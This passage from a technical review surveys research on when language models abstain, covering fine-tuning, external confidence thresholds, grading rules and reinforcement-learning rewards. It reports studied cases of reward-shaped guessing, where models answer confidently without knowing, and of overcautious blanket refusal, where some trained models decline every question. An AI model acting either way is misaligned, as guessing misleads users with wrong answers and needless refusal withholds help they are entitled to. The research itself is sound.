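After a model has learned to abstain, developers often fine-tune it again for a particular task. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Afterward, the model declined unanswerable questions much less often.

Linear probes still separated answerable from unanswerable questions well at every layer of the retrained model. Probes fitted before the HotpotQA training also worked afterwards without adjustment, so the model still represented the difference in much the same way. Shi and colleagues then trained the model to abstain again, and its score recovered substantially within 60 weight updates. They conclude that the model had kept its awareness of what it didn't know and lost only the ability to express it.

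The mixed view predicts this result, but the fast recovery is less impressive than it seems. F1, the usual score on these tests, combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the share of its refusals that are correct. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines everything scores 67%. The gap between a model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions is a better check on selectivity. The table gives both for the model trained on HotpotQA, before and after each of two methods for restoring its abstention.

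| Test | HotpotQA training only | Retrained to abstain | Selected weights restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premises: F1 | 56.5% | 68.6% | 68.3% |
| False premises: gap | 23.3 points | 20.9 points | 17.6 points |
| Nonexistent concepts: F1 | 35.5% | 68.3% | 71.9% |
| Nonexistent concepts: gap | 13.8 points | 8.9 points | 35.8 points |
| Known and unknown questions (KUQ): F1 | 68.5% | 80.4% | 82.9% |
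| KUQ: gap | 50.1 points | 53.8 points | 62.0 points |

Retraining raised F1 in all three tests, but the gap shrank in two of them. In those two, the model had become more willing to decline without becoming more selective. The rapid recovery could therefore be largely a general increase in refusing, which would be easy to learn even if the signal were gone.

The last column is stronger evidence. Shi and colleagues looked for neurons that mattered for abstention but little for HotpotQA, and that had changed a lot during the training. They restored these neurons to their earlier values and adjusted them slightly to fit the rest of the network. The gap widened on four of the five tests, with almost no loss of accuracy on HotpotQA. The new training had evidently disturbed some of the weights that made the model abstain selectively, but left much of the rest usable.

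The experiment began with a chat model, so it shows that a signal can remain after the behaviour is lost, but not that pretraining created the signal. Training on HotpotQA also has some bearing on abstention, because every example supplies an answer, which teaches the model always to give one.

### Abstaining without learning to abstain

If a network already has a good signal of ignorance, a separate program could provide the other two parts. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang and colleagues let the model answer every question. They then estimate its confidence from outside the model and replace the answer with an abstention when the confidence is below a threshold. This threshold is the link, and a developer can change it at any time.

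They compared this with models trained to abstain, using three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. To make the comparison fair, they set the threshold so that both methods answered the same share of questions, c, which they call coverage. The risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, and it splits exactly into parts:

risk = e/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] · G_dis

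Here e is the share of all questions that the original model gets wrong. G_ans is the net number of errors that training turns into right answers, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

In the example of the 90% detector, the model would get 360 of 1,000 questions wrong if it always answered, so e = 0.36. It answers 580, so c = 0.58. Of the 420 it declines, it would have got 324 wrong, so G_dis is about 0.77. If training doesn't change the answers, G_ans is 0 and the risk is 0.621 − 0.559, or about 6.2%, which is 36 errors in 580 answers. If training also corrected 20 of those errors, the risk would fall to 2.8%, even though the model would be no better at choosing when to abstain.

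Something similar happened with TruthRL, a reward-based method. On average, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. The original model, with no abstention training, reached 84.6% using a threshold on semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning. A cruder threshold on the probability of the answer's tokens reached 59.5%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

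The comparison with R-Tuning is more direct evidence about supervised fine-tuning. At the same coverage, R-Tuning had an average risk of 29.0%, compared with 23.6% for the untuned model with the semantic-entropy threshold, which had the lower risk in all nine combinations of model and question set. R-Tuning may have made the answers worse as well as choosing badly when to abstain, and the averages don't separate these effects. But the models had a usable signal before R-Tuning, and the training used it no better than a simple threshold did.

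Zhang and colleagues recommend first training the model to answer more accurately, with no reward for abstaining, and then fitting a probe to predict which answers are correct. This method's average risk at R-Tuning's coverage was 20.9%. So abstention here doesn't require training the model to abstain, though the best version still requires labelled answers.

The accuracy training often made semantic entropy and the other unsupervised measures of confidence less reliable in Llama 3.1 8B, but a new probe fitted to the trained model was still fairly accurate. As in the HotpotQA experiment, the activations seem to have preserved the information better than the model's behaviour did.

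These results make the link look very simple, since the threshold is one number, but the signal is more complex. Computing semantic entropy requires several complete answers to every question. A chat model that says "I don't know" straight away has no such samples to compare, so it has to rely on the information in its activations before the first word. The developers had also already fine-tuned all three models, and had trained at least Llama 3 to refuse questions it got wrong. So although the study can show that further training added little to the signal, the signal may have come from this earlier fine-tuning rather than from pretraining.

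### How well the mixed view holds up

Base Gemma 2 has familiarity features, and two base models learned to predict their own accuracy, which supports the claim that pretraining builds the signal. The claim that fine-tuning links this signal to abstention is consistent with two results: 1,600 rewritten replies had a large effect, and training on HotpotQA led to a loss of abstention. Claude 3.5 Haiku's guess that Michael Batkin plays pickleball also fits, if fine-tuning tied the link to the conversation format.

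The division between pretraining and fine-tuning is probably less clean than the mixed view implies. In the study by Yax and colleagues, fine-tuning added a second signal, although it was useful only near the training questions. Some of the link may also come from pretraining. Recent training text probably includes conversations in which a chatbot declines questions about obscure or invented things. A base model that learns to continue those conversations would learn when to decline as well as how, so it would already have been taught to abstain before any fine-tuning.

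Researchers could test whether fine-tuning creates the link by measuring the commit-abstain margin in a base model and in the chat model built from it, using the same known and unknown questions in the same format. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the base model's margin is +8 on both kinds of question, and the chat model's is +6 on known questions and −2 on unknown ones. Fine-tuning has then created a difference of 8. But if the base model's margins are +10 and +4 and the chat model's are +3 and −3, fine-tuning has only subtracted 7 from both margins. The difference of 6 was inherited, and the mixed view would be wrong about the link.

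The claim that the signal is inherited from pretraining would be wrong if probes on a base model predicted errors no better than the wording of the question does, and did better only after fine-tuning. Kazei compares probes with question wording in chat models, and repeating the comparison on the matching base models would be straightforward.

In a third test, researchers could assign "I don't know" to training questions at random, so that a model learned to decline more often but not when to decline. On the mixed view, the new abstentions should fall on known and unknown questions alike. If they fell mainly on unknown ones, the link between not knowing and abstaining must have existed before fine-tuning.

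Luo and colleagues came close to running this test by rewriting 1,600 random replies. In OLMo2-1B and Gemma3-4B, the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined rose by 3.1 and 5.5 percentage points, and their refusals were correct about as often as before. The extra refusals were thus about as selective as the old ones, which suggests a link that didn't come from the rewritten replies. In Qwen3.5-2B and OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were correct fell by 7 and 4 points, as expected under the mixed view. The other 62,400 examples still taught the models something about when to decline, so a decisive test would have to remove every other admission of ignorance from the fine-tuning data.

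## How grading and reinforcement learning shift the balance between guessing and abstaining

Training does not always favour the simplest behaviour. Developers don't reward a model that always abstains, because it would be useless, but many tests reward guessing. Training will keep a model using its detector of ignorance only if errors score lower than abstentions.

### When a guess pays

Kalai and colleagues' theorem explains why base models make errors. They argue separately that the errors survive later training because the usual tests reward guessing. Under binary grading, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is better than zero. Abstaining never gives the highest expected score when a question has a finite list of plausible answers, because at least one of them must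 have some chance of being right.

A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds. Conversely, a penalty of λ points sets the threshold at λ/(1 + λ).

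In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, a model that always answers gets 640 right and 360 wrong. With the 90% detector, it gets 544 right, gets 36 wrong, and abstains on 420.

| Penalty for an error | Threshold | Always answer | Abstain by the 90% detector | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 640 | 544 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 280 | 508 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −440 | 436 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −2,600 | 220 | 0 |
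| 20 | 95% | −6,560 | −176 | 0 |

Selective abstention scores best only when the penalty for a wrong answer is between about 0.3 and 15 points. Below that range, answering every question scores higher, because the model would have got 96 of the 420 declined questions right. Above it, declining every question scores higher, because the penalties for 36 errors outweigh the points from 544 right answers. Neither of these policies needs a detector. A model with graded confidence could become stricter as the penalty rose, but this detector outputs only yes or no.

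Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that were prominent in 2025. Nine used binary grading, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so a guess may still score higher than "I don't know".

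The choice of scoring could reverse a ranking. All the scores reported for Humanity's Last Exam at the time were below 30%. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, a model that answered everything and got 30% right would score −40 out of 100, and a model that declined every question would rank higher with a score of zero.

The weaker part of the argument is the claim that tests affect training. Running a benchmark doesn't change a model's weights, so benchmarks influence models only if developers use the scores to choose training methods or model versions. That is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't test it. Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test, because it uses the score to update the weights.

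### What each account predicts

If the default account is right, a network that has learned to abstain still tends to decline by default. Rewarding only correct answers should strengthen whatever overrides that tendency, and a modest penalty for errors should quickly restore abstention. If the learned account is right, abstention should fade when nothing rewards it, return only when training rewards it specifically, and stay limited to the tasks used in that training.

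These predictions overlap. Under both accounts, abstention should fall when only right answers count. Penalizing errors is also equivalent to rewarding abstention, as Kalai and colleagues mention in connection with school exams. If the rewards are 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error, adding λ to each and dividing by 1 + λ turns them into 1, t and 0, where t is again λ/(1 + λ). Answering has the higher expected reward under the same conditions as before, but abstaining now receives partial credit. A return of abstention under a penalty would therefore fit both accounts, and how quickly it returns and how far it spreads are better tests.

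### Paying only for right answers

Several of the experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of responses to each question. The training then compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

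Suppose a group has two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. If only right answers earn a reward, each abstention has an advantage of −0.58, the same as a wrong answer. If the rewards are +1 for right, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong, each abstention has an advantage of +0.30, because wrong answers outnumber right ones. If right answers outnumbered wrong ones, the advantage of abstaining would be negative.

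In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of reward to train two chat models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Before training, they told the models to abstain when uncertain.

| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| | Right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| | +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
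| Qwen2.5 7B | No training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| | Right answers only | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| | +1, 0, −1 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |

Rewarding only right answers eliminated abstention in both models. Llama nevertheless made fewer errors than before, because it had rarely abstained and its right answers increased by 17.6 percentage points. Qwen had abstained on a third of the questions, and its errors rose by 18.5 points.

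When only right answers earn a reward, models also stop abstaining on questions they can't answer, which the reward alone doesn't explain. If every answer in a group is wrong, wrong answers and abstentions earn the same, so all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on training. Training reinforces guessing only on questions where a guess sometimes succeeds, yet the model learns to guess on other questions too. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly. The model trained only for right answers was wrong on nearly all of them, while the version trained with +1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers abstained on 84.5%.

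The default account can explain this if training made the signs of knowledge easy enough for even hard questions to trigger. A simpler explanation, compatible with either account, is that training lowered the score of abstaining tokens on every question.

Rewarding models for solving mathematics problems can also make them abstain less. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition problems and rewarded only correct answers. All four then declined fewer unanswerable questions, including factual ones such as where all aliens are located. On unanswerable mathematical word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%.

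*AbstentionBench* reports that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, based on a comparison of two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models (DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1) were trained to imitate other models' written reasoning. The Tülu 3 checkpoints from successive training stages provide better evidence. Their abstention generally improved over the first two stages, then fell when the developers used reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check.

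More written reasoning didn't solve the problem either. In *AbstentionBench*, raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy, but its abstention on unanswerable mathematics problems stayed the same or fell. The model sometimes invented the missing number and continued solving the problem. It also expressed doubt more often in its reasoning than in its final answers.

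That doubt can be useful even if the model doesn't act on it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, compiled 102 expressions, such as "impossible to determine", that mark doubt in reasoning about unanswerable problems. Their program counts these expressions as the model writes and stops the model when they become unusually frequent. A developer can then have it return "I don't know". As with the confidence threshold that Zhang and colleagues used, the step from doubt to abstaining happens outside the network.

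Behaviour alone can't show whether reinforcement learning removes the internal signal to decline or leaves it in place and overrides it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks more generally whether this training creates new features or only strengthens and suppresses existing ones. Researchers could similarly track the "can't answer" and "known answer" features through training that rewards only right answers. If the "known answer" features became active on unfamiliar names, that would support the idea that training had strengthened the override. If the "can't answer" features stayed active but no longer affected the first word, training would have disconnected them from the output without removing them.

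### How training gets stuck at either extreme

Gao and colleagues found that the +1, 0, −1 reward can also fail. Early in training, many groups of responses contained wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers, so abstaining had the advantage in those groups. With a batch size of 64, the smallest of the three tested, Llama soon abstained on every question. All its responses then earned zero, so none had an advantage over another and the model stopped learning.

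Training can get stuck in the same way when the model always answers. Gao and colleagues first rewarded Llama only for right answers, then switched to a reward that favours abstaining whenever the whole group has failed. The model never began to abstain, because it no longer produced any abstentions for the new reward to reinforce. It finished with 55.5% of its answers right and 44.5% wrong.

This result shows that reinforcement learning can't restore a behaviour it never samples, but not that the network has lost the mechanism for abstaining. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the default account, which predicts that abstention should come back easily. A response can be too rare to appear in training while the network still contains much of what produces it. If the commit-abstain margin is +11.5, the best abstaining token is about 100,000 times less likely than the best answering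 one, and training might never sample it. The network could still have a tendency to decline, with a stronger tendency to answer outweighing it.

Gao and colleagues avoided both problems by mixing the rewards. In the first stage, they rewarded only right answers on half of the questions. On the other half, they rewarded abstaining if no response in the group was right, and penalised it otherwise. The second stage used only this conditional reward. Llama then got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, and abstained on 40.6%. Compared with the plain +1, 0, −1 reward, this raised the share of right answers by 7.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 5.2.

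Depending on the reward, the same model collapsed early in training into either constant abstention or constant guessing, so the collapse into abstention alone doesn't show that abstaining is simpler than guessing.

### The size of the penalty

If reinforcement learning works as the scoring formula predicts, models should abstain more often as the reward for abstaining rises. Wei and colleagues varied this reward, r, while keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. If p is the probability of being right, answering has the higher expected score when 2p − 1 > r, or p > (1 + r)/2. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents supplied.

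| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to +0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 points, 6.1 of which replaced right answers and 3.6 wrong ones. The model would thus have got about 63% of the newly declined questions right, which is between the two thresholds, as expected. The step from −0.5 to 0 fits less well, since the model would have got only about 13% of the newly declined questions right.

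In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested a wider range of penalties. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles that ask which islanders always tell the truth and which always lie. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and an error earned −λ. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its errors fell to a few percent. At λ = 10, errors were below 1%.

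At λ = 20 the model abstained on everything. The threshold for answering is then 95%, which may be hard for a small model to reach on any puzzle. Malformed or overlong replies also receive half the penalty, which makes a short "I don't know" even safer.

The run with λ = 10 nearly ended the same way. After about 80 training steps, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles, but by step 300 it abstained on only 10% of them. Its abstention rate on the harder ones stayed above 95% throughout. The model learned to abstain on nearly everything before it learned to abstain selectively, as one would expect if the fixed reply is simpler to learn. But the threshold at λ = 10 is 91%, so if the model wasn't yet that reliable on the easier puzzles, abstaining on nearly all of them was the best policy at that stage. The order may reflect the model's improving skill at puzzles as much as the simplicity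 of abstaining.

When Mohamadi and colleagues kept asking the λ = 1 model until it gave an answer, up to 64 times, its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and its right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. About four in five of the new answers were right. On a puzzle, "I don't know" can mean that one attempt at the reasoning failed. Asking again doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, such as someone's birthday.

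A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, had similar but less pronounced results on the harder problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The last three columns apply different penalties to the reported rates, per 100 problems.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Near 0% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
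| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Each of these three models scores best under the penalty it trained with. The one-point penalty removed about five wrong answers for each right answer lost. With the ten-point penalty, the model lost about three right answers for each wrong answer it avoided, which still improves the score when a wrong answer subtracts ten times as many points as a right answer adds.

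Mohamadi and colleagues also compared these models with one trained to state its confidence, which abstained when that confidence fell below a threshold. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the models trained to abstain scored higher when errors were penalized. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a threshold on the untrained model's uncertainty was about as good as TruthRL at choosing which factual questions to decline. The two studies used different tasks and measured confidence differently, so their results needn't conflict.

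### Whether rewarded abstention spreads

A better way to distinguish between the accounts is to reward abstention on some tasks and test it on others. Shi, Zhao and Song repeated their mathematics training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution. Only "I don't know" earned the reward on these problems. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined after training.

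| Model | Word problems, standard training | Word problems, with unanswerable examples | Factual questions, standard training | Factual questions, with unanswerable examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Training on mathematics taught three of the four models to decline factual questions too, which suggests that abstention doesn't stay tied to the trained task. Accuracy on answerable mathematics fell by at most 10 points, and usually by much less, so the models had not learned to decline every mathematics problem. But the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything except mathematics would also have scored close to 100%.

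The two chat models often reached a high refusal rate within 50 training steps, while the 7-billion-parameter base model took 100 to 150. This fits a default set up by earlier fine-tuning, but it fits the learned account equally well, since the chat models had already been trained when to decline. Instruction-following could also explain the difference, because all four models were instructed to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, and chat models are better at following instructions. The smallest model needed unanswerable versions of 30% of the problems before it learned much, but it also differs in size and specialised training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chat training.

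Experiments in the other direction included answerable questions. Gao and colleagues took the models trained on Natural Questions and tested them on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). After training with the +1, 0, −1 reward, Llama abstained on 3.0% of GSM8K, where it made few errors, and on 28.1% of BIG-Bench Hard, where it made many. On BIG-Bench Hard, its right answers fell by 10.9 percentage points and its wrong answers by 15.1. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced right answers by about 17 points, so some of the selectivity had carried over. Qwen's extra abstentions on BIG-Bench Hard were barely better than random.

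The type of training may also affect how abstention spreads to other tasks. Wei and colleagues trained Llama on factual questions and tested it on GSM8K, a set of math problems. After reinforcement learning with the +1, 0, −1 reward, it abstained on only 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right. After R-Tuning, the supervised method, it abstained on 91.3%. Most of those abstentions were justified, rather than overcautious, if R-Tuning damaged Llama's math performance about as much as ordinary supervised training on the same factual questions did. That training reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 83.0% to 16.3%, perhaps because the model stopped writing out its working.

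*Abstain-R1* (2026) compares supervised training with reinforcement learning on a model with 3 billion parameters. Supervised training on worked examples led to the most refusals of unanswerable questions, but also to the most false refusals among the trained versions. It also made the model clearly worse on answerable questions. Reinforcement learning gave a better balance. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, unlike supervised training on fixed examples, compares the model's own responses, so an unnecessary abstention scores lower than a correct answer in the same group.

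The transfer in Llama is evidence against the strongest form of the learned account, but it doesn't establish that abstaining is the default. Reward could have strengthened a link between abstaining and existing signs of uncertainty, which are not specific to one subject.

### Telling a model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each test's instructions, so that a model can adjust its caution. Mohamadi and colleagues tried something close to this with 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner. They gave the models school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions, allowed them to abstain, stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. At a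 penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 99%. A model that got 90% of questions right and 10% wrong would average −9.1 points per question, compared with zero if it always abstained.

Training with stated penalties helped only a little. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on MATH with a penalty that varied by problem and appeared in the prompt. The model mostly learned one average level of caution. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty.

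Other instructions work better than stating a numerical penalty. On *AbstentionBench*, a prompt describing the kinds of question that a model should decline increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. In a pilot study for *Abstain-R1*, including one unanswerable example in the prompt was enough to make a model start abstaining. These prompts include a description or example of when to decline, whereas a numerical penalty requires the model to estimate its chance of being right and compare that with a threshold, which ordinary training may never have taught it to do.

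How rarely those 11 models abstained also depends on the questions, since Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of those on *KGHaluBench*. Exam questions always have an answer, and most contain no unfamiliar name that might trigger an abstention. The models named in both studies date from 2025, and later ones may abstain more or less often.
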